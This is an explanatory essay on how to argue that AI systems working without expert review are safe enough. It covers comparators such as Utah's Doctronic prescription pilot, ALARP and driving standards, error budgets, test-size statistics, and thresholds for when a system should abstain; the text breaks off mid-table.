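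The law imposes no general duty to check every output. The clearest exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exemptions for police and border authorities. Elsewhere, a developer might argue that remote supervision and a working stop button are proportionate. That argument would be weaker for a system whose outputs nobody can judge, because a right to reverse an output helps little if nobody can tell that the output is wrong.

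The requirement was due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2026. Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, including many medical devices. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules.

### Looking for reasons to doubt the argument

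The main criticism of safety cases, which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson made in 2011, is that people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to find it. The Nimrod review gave her a strong example. Many of the people involved had assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated its safety case as paperwork.

This bias is more dangerous when nobody checks the outputs. Each time the specialist overruled the software, she gave its developer a counterexample. After she leaves, the developer stops getting them, and a month with no reported problems could mean either that the software is working well or that it is missing disease.

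Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's approach to writing safety cases, requires the writer to record and investigate "defeaters", which are specific reasons why a claim might be false. If the evidence doesn't rebut a defeater, the developer must change the system, weaken the claim, or state the doubt and explain why it is acceptable.

One defeater for the clinic's claim is that a busy nurse may take worse photographs than the trial's staff did. The developer could test this by having specialists examine a few hundred of the clinic's patients and comparing their findings with the software's. Another is that the trial may have excluded people with cataracts, which cloud the image. If so, the developer could test the software on such patients or remove them from the operating domain. Passing these tests would be evidence for the claim because they could have shown it to be wrong.

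Safety engineers already have methods for finding such doubts. Becker and colleagues examined each of 24 functions of a lane-centring system using seven prompts, such as "loss of function", "more than intended" and "incorrect direction". They identified 153 possible malfunctions, of which 113 could lead to a hazard. For autonomous systems, Hawkins and colleagues suggest adding a prompt for information that is "erroneous but credible". Hodge and colleagues automate part of the search. One language model generates unusual situations for a robot, a second reviews them critically, and a simulator shows which ones make the robot fail. They report that this finds more hazards than the baseline methods they compared it with.

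The reply to Leveson is only partly convincing as long as developers choose their own defeaters, because a company that wants to sell its software can list doubts that are easy to dismiss. A reviewer from outside the company should be free to add others and have the time and data to test them, though even an honest list can miss doubts that nobody thought of.

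## Safe compared with what?

The eye clinic's safety case allows the software to send home up to 3 people with the disease for every 1,000 it screens. An outside reviewer could accept all the evidence that the software meets this limit and still ask why 3 is good enough. The answer depends on the comparator, which is the care, driver or process that people judge the AI's safety against.

The clinic could choose the best expert, the average practitioner, the service patients actually get, or nothing at all. Suppose the best eye specialist in the country would miss 1 of the 20 people with the disease, while an average practitioner would miss 4. Most of the clinic's patients can see neither. What they have is a visiting specialist, as good as the best, with time for one patient in four. These invented figures lead to the following results for 1,000 patients:

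| | People with the disease who are missed | Healthy people referred |
|---|---|---|
| The software | 2 | 49 |
| Best expert examines everyone | 1 | 10 |
| Average practitioner examines everyone | 4 | 78 |
| Visiting specialist examines one in four | 15 | 2 |
| Nothing | 20 | 0 |

If only missed disease counts, the same software fails against the best expert and passes against the other three.

Doing nothing is harder to beat than it looks, because it sends no healthy people to hospital. The software sends 49 healthy people on a long trip, and they compete for appointments with the 18 who are ill. If the hospital has room for 40 of the 67 people referred and picks them at random, it will see only about 11 of the ill people. That is still much better than none, but a developer who counted only the ill people the software missed would overstate its benefit.

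### Utah's reasoning about prescription renewals

Utah has had to choose a comparator for a real system. In January 2026 the state launched a pilot in which a chatbot from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs, mostly for chronic conditions. A doctor initially reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, but the state plans to phase out that review. In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's full health record before renewing a drug.

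The office agreed that full records would be better. Doctronic relies on a database that shows which drugs pharmacies have dispensed. A full record may also show that a patient's kidneys are failing, that she has recently become pregnant, or that a specialist stopped the drug last month even though the old prescription still looks active.

But the office found that existing ways to renew a prescription often lack this information too. Emergency doctors may have only the same database or the patient's word to go on. A clinic doctor covering for a colleague may work through a queue of requests with little review of each. Utah also lets pharmacists give an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's approval. The office concluded that requiring full records would hold the AI to a standard that several of the existing methods don't meet.

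The office called its own comparison "not a complete defense" of Doctronic, for two reasons. An emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may remember her, but a chatbot can do neither. A long medical history also matters most in chronic disease, because the right dose can change as the patient's body changes.

Its solution is largely to limit which drugs are eligible. The list already excluded controlled substances, injections and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, and the office argued that full records would add only modest protection for the rest. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and note why any decline. Strictly requiring records could shut out people with no regular doctor, who make up 22.1% of Utah's adults by one estimate. The office also proposed removing flecainide, which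 treats irregular heartbeats, and similar drugs from the list.

This is a more careful argument than "better than nothing", but it has gaps. The office proposed requiring up-to-date laboratory results for some drugs that would stay on the list, including three that prevent blood clots. This seems inconsistent with its claim that the list already left out the drugs for which records matter most. It also cited the doctors' review of every renewal as a reason full records would add little, but that reason no longer applies once the review ends.

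Another problem is that the office compared the information available to each channel rather than how many patients each one harms. It acknowledged that precise national data on how carefully clinics review renewals are limited. Its figure for the harm of leaving things as they are is about 125,000 American deaths a year associated with patients not taking their medicines. That figure covers every reason for not taking them, but renewals can help only patients who stop because they can't get one. About three months after launch, an update on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefit.

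The comparison would be even weaker for new treatment. A pharmacist's emergency refill continues a doctor's decision, so it is no precedent for an AI that makes the decision itself. Utah has since approved three more health pilots, which could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*).

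### The boards' objections

On 20 April, about two weeks before the memorandum, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) had asked the state to suspend the pilot. In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment of the dose, side effects, interactions with other drugs and whether the drug still works. Without one, it said, a patient could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board also complained that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live.

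The board compared the AI with what a doctor should do at each renewal, while the AI office compared it with what often happens. Both descriptions can be accurate. If many clinics approve refills without much thought, the AI may be no worse than they are, but copying their practice would make a known weakness of the health system an accepted standard.

Members of the medical and pharmacy boards also objected to particular drugs. The memorandum groups their comments, which were not a formal position of either board, into three concerns: drugs for irregular heartbeats, bleeding caused by blood thinners, and the risks of steroids and diuretics when records are incomplete. Alan Smith, a family doctor who chairs the medical board, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that blood thinners can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He often finds that a patient's medical history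 has changed after six months.

The office took up several of these points. Besides removing the heart-rhythm drugs, it proposed that the chatbot ask patients on blood thinners about bruising, bleeding, new painkillers and planned surgery, and pass any "yes" to a doctor. This helps only if the patient notices the symptom and reports it. The State of Utah's slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, list one drug as removed.

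The state declined to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) states that the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor was reviewing every decision. That reply addresses the pilot's first phase, but the board's concern also applies to the later phases.

Utah's slides also compare the AI with the average practitioner: doctors who review the AI's recommendations agree with them as often as they agree with each other. The American College of Physicians (2026) responded in a letter to the board that agreement with doctors does not by itself show that the AI is safe to work alone. If two doctors both overlook a failing kidney, an AI that also overlooks it will agree with them. The college wants independent evidence on whether the system misses important problems, causes medication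 errors or treats underserved groups worse.

Other critics would judge the chatbot against medical devices or human doctors instead of existing refill services. Deseret News (2026) reports that some legal experts argue the chatbot should meet the standard for medical devices, whose makers must show that the devices are safe and effective before wide use. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, supports AI prescribing in principle but wants rigorous standards like those for human doctors, who train for years before getting a licence (ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026)).

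### Rules for deciding what risk is acceptable

Safety regulators have argued about comparators for much longer than AI developers have. British workplace law requires employers to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The phrase rests on a 1949 court judgment about a coal mine. An employer must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that a measure can cost more than its benefits are worth and still be required. Spending £1 million to prevent five people from bruising their knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

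Under this rule, the clinic would have to show that its software is better than nothing and also consider what else it could do. Suppose a specialist in the city would read the software's 933 all-clears for £5 each and find one of the two missed patients. The clinic would pay about £4,700 to find one person who might otherwise go blind, and it would struggle to argue that this cost was grossly disproportionate. It wouldn't need the best expert, because HSE normally looks for recognised good practice rather than the standard of the few organisations that do better. ALARP's weakness is that it sets no numerical threshold, so two honest assessors can disagree about when the clinic has done enough.

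French railways use a simpler rule, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing one. This gives the clinic a numerical limit, but a very lenient one. The visiting specialist's service misses 15 people, so software that missed 14 would pass. If no service exists, the rule sets hardly any limit, so it is weakest where no expert can check the AI.

In 2017, a German government ethics commission proposed that automated driving should have a positive risk balance, meaning that total harm is lower with the technology than it would be without it. Unlike the railway rule, this condition counts changes in people's behaviour. Driverless taxis that crash half as often per kilometre as cars with human drivers could still increase injuries if most of their passengers would otherwise have taken a much safer train. But because the condition covers only total harm,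 a fleet that saved many drivers and killed a few more cyclists than before could still meet it.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for roads that are safer than they would otherwise be, and for self-driving vehicles that are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The careful and competent standard is already the legal benchmark for human driving, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. It is stricter than a standard based on the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

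The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had considered two other standards, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault and the average driver. In a later consultation, 56% of respondents favoured the careful and competent driver and 39% were against. In the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published in June, the government rejects a higher standard because nobody has defined one that can be measured, and because it expects extra requirements to delay vehicles that could save lives.

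Measuring the chosen standard is difficult too, because nobody publishes a crash rate for careful and competent drivers. Records such as Waymo's mainly compare driverless cars with human drivers in general. The government therefore plans to assess behaviour, such as how well a vehicle anticipates hazards and obeys traffic rules. It assumes that vehicles which behave like good drivers will have good safety results. That assumption may be wrong if the vehicles also make mistakes a human driver never would, and the department expects automated vehicles to introduce some different risks.

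A medical version of the British test would be based on how many patients a competent practitioner misses when she is neither tired nor rushed. In the clinic, that number would probably lie between the best expert's 1 and the average practitioner's 4, so a limit of 3 could be defensible.

### Should places without experts accept a lower standard?

The argument for accepting one is that withholding help also harms people. For every 1,000 patients the clinic leaves unscreened while it waits for better software, 18 go home with a disease that today's software would have found. These patients can go blind, though nobody records them as victims of a safety decision. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, Mello (2026) similarly argues that the Utah pilot deserves analysis rather than dismissal, because many patients can't easily reach or pay for a doctor and shortages of rural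 clinicians are getting worse. Mello is a Stanford professor who is also on the state's advisory group for healthcare AI.

The gap can be much wider in poorer countries. *Deus Sine Machina*, an editorial on AI in endoscopy (Iwasaki, Kawanishi and Bazerbachi, 2026), cites a survey of 87 doctors in four eastern African countries. Only six performed ERCP, a procedure that can save people with infected bile ducts. AI might make such a procedure slightly better in a rich hospital, but the editorial argues that elsewhere it could guide a doctor through a procedure that patients otherwise would not get.

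Yet the same editorial calls for "a higher bar, not a lower one" where AI trains doctors who have no expert beside them. In a well-staffed hospital, a supervisor or second reader may catch the AI's mistake. Without either, a mistake that the AI states confidently reaches the patient, and a trainee with no other teacher may learn the wrong technique from the AI.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because one is about the service and the other is about the software. With no specialist to correct its errors, the clinic's software has to make fewer of them to meet the same limit. A poor district might reasonably accept a worse service than a city hospital provides, but it still needs better software than the hospital does to provide that service.

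The fear of a permanent double standard is harder to answer. Once the software is running, a health ministry may see less reason to pay for a specialist, and the lack of one will go on justifying the software. Any comparison with having no specialist should therefore have an expiry date. If a remote reading service becomes affordable next year, the clinic should have to compare its software with that.

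AI could also displace care that people already have. Utah's slides list concerns people raised with the state, including that patients will bypass providers they trust and that rural health systems will struggle to adapt. If a clinic loses income because patients renew their prescriptions online, it may close, and the patients who still rely on it would lose their doctor.

Even when total harm falls, some people can be harmed who would not have been before. Suppose the eye clinic cancels the specialist's visits when it adopts the software. She used to see about 5 of the 20 people with the disease and found nearly all of them. The software will miss one in ten, so for every 2,000 patients screened, it will miss about one person she would have found. The clinic could avoid much of this harm by keeping her visits and using the software for everyone else, if it can still pay her.

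A lower standard is easiest to defend for people who have no alternative, but they may not be the ones who use the service. Drug Topics (2026) points out that Doctronic's patients need online access and must photograph their old prescription labels, which could exclude people with little access to technology. Someone with a good doctor may use the chatbot because it is quicker, and in that case it should be compared with the doctor. Utah's AI office acknowledges that it doesn't know how the pilot's users differ from other patients. If Doctronic tracks why people decline to share their health records, as the office recommends, the answers may begin to show how many have no regular doctor.

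## How is an error budget set, and how much testing shows it is met?

After choosing a comparator, a developer needs a numerical limit to test against. This limit, the error budget, is the number or rate of dangerous errors that a deployment may cause before someone has to change or stop it.

The term "error budget" comes from software operations, where the errors are usually outages or failed requests. Real Python's *error budget* gives the example of a service that aims to handle 99.9% of requests successfully, so 1,000 out of a million may fail. If 420 have failed, the team has used 42% of its budget. Under Google's *Example Error Budget Policy*, a team can keep releasing new features while it stays within its budget, but if it exceeds the budget within a four-week period, it halts all releases except the most urgent fixes.

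A budget for harm can't work quite like this, because some harm is permanent, such as a patient losing her sight. A downtime budget refills as old outages drop out of the period that counts. Google Cloud (2018) also concedes that a month-long release freeze after a major outage may be unacceptable in practice, and suggests that teams could slow releases instead.

Halting releases may also be the wrong response, because it leaves the current version running. If that version is harming patients, the operator has to restrict its use, bring back human review or shut it down, and the safety case should state in advance which of these will happen. The operator also can't treat unspent budget as permission to take more risks. Under Britain's ALARP rule, it must still adopt any further safety measure whose cost isn't grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Finally, the eye clinic's software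 can't detect when it has wrongly sent a patient home, so its errors can't be counted automatically like a server's failed requests.

### Target failure rates in engineering

Safety engineers express their limits as target failure rates. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). The sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs lists the limits for each level, both for systems that have to act no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, and for systems used more often. A "demand" is an occasion when the system has to act.

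| Level | Rarely used: most failures allowed | Frequently used: most dangerous failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 demands | 1 in 100,000 hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 demands | 1 in 1 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 demands | 1 in 10 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 demands | 1 in 100 million hours |

HSE says that even at the strictest level, nobody may claim fewer than one dangerous failure per billion hours of frequent or continuous use.

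The unit of an error budget matters as much as the number. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that flight-control failures are most likely during take-off and landing, so a limit per flight may make more sense than one per hour. For an AI that handles separate patients, the natural choice is a limit per case.

Civil aviation also uses the figure of one per billion hours, which it derived by dividing a budget. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, aviation started from an estimate that aircraft systems caused about four accidents in every 10 million flying hours, and set a target of less than one in the same number of hours. It then assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, and gave each a hundredth of the target. Littlewood and Strigini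 calculate that at this rate, in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, there is about a 10% chance that a given critical system fails catastrophically at least once.

The probability of some hazards can't be estimated. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, explains that so many factors can lead to an evacuation that nobody can determine the probability of each scenario. For the cabin equipment involved, the regulator accepts specific design features or reliability demonstrations instead. An AI developer could offer similar evidence for a hazard it can't quantify, which would be more honest than inventing a probability.

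### A budget for 100,000 cases

In a hypothetical service, an AI renews 100,000 prescriptions a year and no doctor reviews them. The operator compares the service with existing ways to renew a prescription and decides to tolerate at most 10 serious harms a year. Not every dangerous error will cause serious harm, since some patients will take a drug they should have stopped and be unharmed. If one in ten does, the AI can make at most 100 dangerous errors a year, or one per 1,000 prescriptions.

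If a doctor had reviewed every renewal and caught 90% of the dangerous errors, the AI could have made 1,000 such errors and left only 100 uncaught. An error rate of one in 100 cases would then have been good enough.

The assumption that one error in ten causes harm deserves as much scrutiny as the AI. If one error in five actually causes harm, the AI may make at most one error in 2,000 cases.

The operator also has to say whether 10 harms a year is a maximum or an average. Because harms happen at random, a service that averages 10 a year will exceed 10 in about four years out of ten. To have a 95% chance of staying within 10 in a given year, it would have to average about 6.

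If the service grows to a million cases a year and the limit stays at 10 harms, the AI must make no more than one dangerous error per 10,000 cases. If the operator keeps the old error rate instead, it accepts 100 harms a year. That may be defensible if the care the AI replaces would have harmed more people, but the operator should make that choice openly.

The next step is to divide the budget among hazards. One possible division is:

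| Hazard | Serious harms allowed a year | Share of errors that cause serious harm | Errors allowed a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI renews a drug that a new illness or pregnancy has made dangerous | 4 | 1 in 5 | 20 |
| AI misses a dangerous interaction with another drug | 2 | 1 in 10 | 20 |
| AI wrongly refuses a renewal and the patient goes without | 2 | 1 in 25 | 50 |
| Hazards nobody has thought of | 2 | 1 in 5 | 10 |
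| Total | 10 | 1 in 10 | 100 |

Unlike aviation's equal shares, this division allows more of the errors that do less damage. It also counts wrong refusals, which a developer could otherwise increase without limit to make the renewals look safer. The size of the reserve is a guess, but without a reserve the developer would be claiming that its list of hazards is complete.

### The rule of three

How many test cases would show that the AI makes dangerous errors in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases? Call the true error rate p. The chance that the AI gets through one case without a dangerous error is 1 − p, and the chance that it gets through n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants enough cases that an AI with an error rate right at the limit would have only a 5% chance of passing by luck:

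(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n is about 3/p. This is called the rule of three. If n independent cases produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

The prescription service therefore needs about 3,000 test cases without an error. If a doctor were there to catch 90% of its errors, it would need about 300.

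This means that unsafe AIs rarely pass, not that an AI which passes has a 95% chance of being safe. If 20 developers each tested an AI that errs in exactly 1 in 1,000 cases, about one would see no errors.

An AI that only just meets the budget will usually fail the test. To have an even chance of completing 3,000 cases without a dangerous error, it needs a true error rate of about 1 in 4,300. The developer can instead plan a test that allows one failure in about 4,700 cases, or two in about 6,300, but must choose between these plans before testing starts. If the developer simply adds cases after each failure until the AI passes, an AI that exceeds the budget gets extra chances to pass.

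*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies this discipline to AI agents at work. Its method tests an agent together with a rule for sending some of its cases to a human. The developer sets the rule on one group of cases, freezes it, and then tests it on new cases. The system qualifies only if the lower confidence limit on its success rate reaches the target, and any later change requires a new test. In the paper's example, which had 750 clinical audit cases in total, two systems qualified at a target of 76%. That target is far below 99.9%, and even 750 cases without an error would show only that the error rate is below 1 in 250.

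Chatrath and colleagues also ask how good the human reviewers must be for the system to qualify. Applying their calculation to the prescription service's safety case would expose an optimistic assumption. If 900 clean cases show that the AI errs less than once in 300 cases, reviewers must catch at least 70% of its errors to bring the rate down to 1 in 1,000, and the developer would need evidence that they do.

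Dividing the budget increases the amount of testing needed. The table allows 20 errors a year from new illnesses and pregnancies, or 1 in 5,000 cases, and showing that the AI meets this limit takes about 15,000 error-free cases.

Testing also has the problem of human checking, because experts must judge whether each case contains a dangerous error. If they notice only 60% of such errors, finding none in 3,000 cases shows only that the true rate is below about 1 in 600.

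### Rates too low to show by testing

A few thousand cases is manageable, but the rule of three requires far more when failures have to be very rare. Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. In 2013, traffic crashes killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. To show with 95% confidence that they do no worse, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years.

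Jones (2025) calls the 400-year figure "just silly" in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. He calculates that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. His arithmetic is right, but Kalra and Paddock wanted to know what a developer could prove before release, and a company with 100,000 driverless cars on public roads has already released them.

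They found that a few million miles could be enough to test rates of injuries and crashes, which are much more common than deaths. These tests are useful, but they provide little evidence about deaths unless driverless cars' crashes are about as deadly as human drivers'. Cars that avoided most minor bumps but occasionally failed to see a pedestrian at high speed could have a low crash rate and a high death rate.

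Aviation's targets are far harder to test. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers running 10 copies continuously would wait about 114,000 years on average for the first failure, or about 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, allow an exception for systems that rarely receive an input but can process one quickly. If a system gets one input a day in real use and a tester can run one every tenth of a second, the testing time falls to 1.32 years. The prescription service is more like this than like an aircraft, because a computer could work through a year of past cases much faster than patients send in new ones. But the tester must also check whether each answer is correct, and Butler and Finelli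 warn that this often takes much longer than producing the answer.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion using a different argument. They calculate that if an observer knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. For a 50% chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer would need to have already seen it run for a billion hours without failing.

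Other evidence does little to fill the gap. Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less, because the faults that cause errors most often appear first. In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A good development record also helps only a little. If a company's last eight products all met their targets and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is 90%, which is far too low for a system that must almost never fail.

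In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stand by the earlier argument but reject the idea that it sets one numerical limit for all systems. Faster computers have made much longer simulated tests possible, which leaves doubt about whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the answers is right. IEC 61508 has the same difficulty. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

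A developer that can't show its system meets such a target could keep it off the market or ask the public to accept a weaker target at first. Littlewood and Strigini say that accepting a weaker target should be an open political decision about acceptable risk.

### Adding other evidence to the tests

The rule of three leaves out everything known about a system before the test. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge because it starts with a degree of belief and updates it as evidence arrives. It normally needs a complete "prior", which assigns a probability to every possible error rate. Few experts could justify a prior in such detail, and when a test produces no failures, the result can depend largely on the prior chosen.

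Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. An assessor might say only that she is 90% confident that the AI errs no more than once in 100,000 cases. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever one leaves her least confident after the test. When there are no failures, the worst case has only two possibilities: either the AI exactly meets its engineering goal, or its error rate is just over the limit. Her confidence that the AI is within the limit is then at least:

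θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Here θ is her confidence before the test, g is the engineering goal, p is the limit and n is the number of clean cases. For the prescription service, with a goal of 1 error in 100,000 and a limit of 1 in 1,000, this gives:

| Confidence before the test that the AI meets its goal | Clean cases needed for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 750 |
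| 50% | about 3,000 |
| 10% | about 5,200 |

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) used the method to revisit the 275 million miles. An assessor who is 90% confident before testing that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that they are at least as safe as human drivers, while an assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million.

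This only partly answers Littlewood and Strigini, because most of the assurance may come from the assessor's starting belief. An assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs no test. Strigini, whose message Jones was answering, accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it.

The starting belief therefore needs evidence of its own. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from a simple safety subsystem that doesn't use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional means. In the prescription service, this might be a short program that blocks every renewal of a listed drug. But the program would justify confidence only about the drugs on the list.

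The conservative method also requires much more testing once failures occur. Zhao and colleagues considered a fleet that had caused 43 deaths and had to meet a limit 20% below the human death rate. The conventional calculation requires about 5 billion miles, while the conservative one requires 79 billion, even when the assessor starts with 90% confidence in the cars. So many deaths would be very unlikely if the cars were as good as she believed, so they are strong evidence against her belief.

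### What breaks the sums

These calculations hold only if the test cases resemble the real ones. Suppose the developer tests the prescription service on patients with complete records, but 5% of its real patients have important gaps in theirs. If the AI makes a dangerous error in 1 in 20 of those cases, those cases alone produce 250 errors a year, two and a half times the budget. Deliberately difficult test cases are useful for finding faults, but they don't give the error rate in ordinary use unless the tester adjusts for how often such cases occur.

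Even a representative test can miss errors concentrated in a small group. If 2% of patients are pregnant, a random sample of 3,000 includes about 60 of them. If the AI makes no errors on those 60, that shows only that its error rate among pregnant patients is below about 1 in 20. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 pregnant patients, so the developer would have to seek them out. *CUBICS* (2026) similarly estimates a separate failure probability for each kind of situation in safety-related machine learning.

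Records that count failures without separating them by type can hide a similar problem. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that decides when to intervene in a car's driving. If the records don't show whether the software intervened needlessly or failed to intervene, even an assessor who tries to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. The prescription service should record wrong renewals and wrong refusals separately, because in the example one kind is up to five times as likely as the other to cause serious harm.

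The test cases may also be less independent than they look. If the 3,000 cases are five renewals each for 600 patients, and the AI tends to make the same mistake every time it sees the same patient, the test provides little more evidence than 600 independent cases would, and shows only that the error rate is below about 1 in 200. Chatrath and colleagues recommend grouping each patient's cases in the analysis, and they don't count repeated runs of one case as new evidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the conservative method to tests where one failure makes the next more likely.

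Updates can undo much of the evidence. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the system. Zhao and colleagues calculate the effect for a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death before an update. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further test miles. If she is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million more. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. The old version needed fewer because she was 90% confident that it met a very strict goal, whereas she can say only that the new one is probably no worse than the old.

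Google's example policy is for a service that releases new server code every day. If the prescription service updated its AI only once a month and tested each version on 3,000 new cases, experts would have to grade 36,000 cases a year. The developer could reduce this number by updating less often, or by showing that a change can't affect the AI's decisions. It can't do either if the supplier changes the model without telling the developer.

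The budget is also misleading if one fault affects every copy of the system at once. Doctors don't usually all start making the same mistake at the same time, but a faulty update could make every copy of the AI approve the wrong dose of a drug that accounts for 5% of renewals. The service handles about 274 cases a day, so it would make about 14 dangerous errors a day. If one in ten caused serious harm, these errors would use up the year's budget in about a week.

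Adding a second AI as a check may help less than expected. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even separately developed programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. If two systems each err once in 1,000 cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only once in a million cases. Suppose instead that 1% of cases are hard, and each system errs independently on a tenth of those and on no others. Each still errs once in 1,000 cases overall, but both are wrong once in 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

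A yearly average can hide this danger. A 1% chance each year of a fault that seriously harms 1,000 people adds an average of 10 serious harms a year, which is the whole budget. The fault would cause no harm in most years, and a test run before it appeared couldn't detect it. The operator therefore needs a separate limit on how much harm a single fault may do before someone stops it. For the faulty dose, a limit of two serious harms would mean stopping those renewals within about a day and a half.

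## When should a system abstain if nobody will take over?

Stopping the renewals would protect patients from the faulty dose, but anyone who couldn't get the drug elsewhere would soon run out of it. An AI that abstains on a single case creates the same problem on a smaller scale. Whether abstaining is safe depends on the default outcome, which is what happens to the case if nobody takes over.

The usual rule for deciding when to abstain comes from C. K. Chow, an early researcher in pattern recognition. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, traces it to papers from 1957 and 1970. Suppose a wrong action costs L, a right one costs nothing and abstaining costs c, where "cost" can mean any kind of harm. If the system has a probability p of being right, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)L. Acting is better than abstaining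 when this is less than c, which means:

p > 1 − c/L

The rule works only if the system's confidence is well calibrated. Someone also has to estimate c, which depends heavily on whether an expert is available.

### How losing the expert changes the threshold

In these three invented cases, a wrong action always costs 10.

| Case | If the system abstains | c | Act only if confidence exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
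| An expert is available | The expert decides | 1 | 0.9 |
| A patient has no other care | The illness goes untreated | 4 | 0.6 |
| An agent may delete a file | The file stays where it is | 0.1 | 0.99 |

When an expert takes over, c is the cost of the review plus the expected cost of the expert's mistakes, as in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention…* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026). If a review costs 0.5, a mistake costs 10 and the expert is wrong in 5% of cases, c is 0.5 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.

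Without an expert, c is the harm of the default outcome, so the threshold can rise or fall. The threshold for treating the patient falls from 0.9 to 0.6 because going untreated is worse than waiting for a specialist. The agent's threshold for deleting a file rises to 0.99 because leaving the file alone does even less harm than taking up a reviewer's time. If a developer kept the threshold at 0.9 in both cases, some patients would go without treatment that would probably have helped them, and the agent would delete some files it should have left alone.

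A lower threshold doesn't make the medical system safer than it was with the expert. At 75% confidence, acting has an expected harm of 2.5, which is less than the 4 for no treatment but more than the 1 for the expert. The rule only picks the less harmful option, and the total harm may still exceed the error budget. In that case the developer has to improve the system, narrow its operating domain or keep it out of use.

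The estimate of c also needs outside review. A company that has to pay for wrong treatments, but not for patients its system turns away, has a reason to set c too low, which makes the system abstain too often.

### When the hardest cases are the most urgent

Using a single threshold means assuming that abstaining is equally harmful in every case. That assumption can be badly wrong in medicine, where an unusual set of symptoms may make a patient both harder to diagnose and more urgent to treat.

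Suppose an AI in a remote clinic chooses treatments for 1,000 patients. It is 97% confident about 800 routine patients, 70% confident about another 100 routine patients, and 60% confident about 100 urgent ones. A wrong treatment costs 10. Leaving a patient untreated costs 1 if the case is routine and 8 if it is urgent. If the AI's confidence is calibrated, the expected costs are:

| Threshold | Clear routine cases | Unclear routine cases | Urgent cases | Total |
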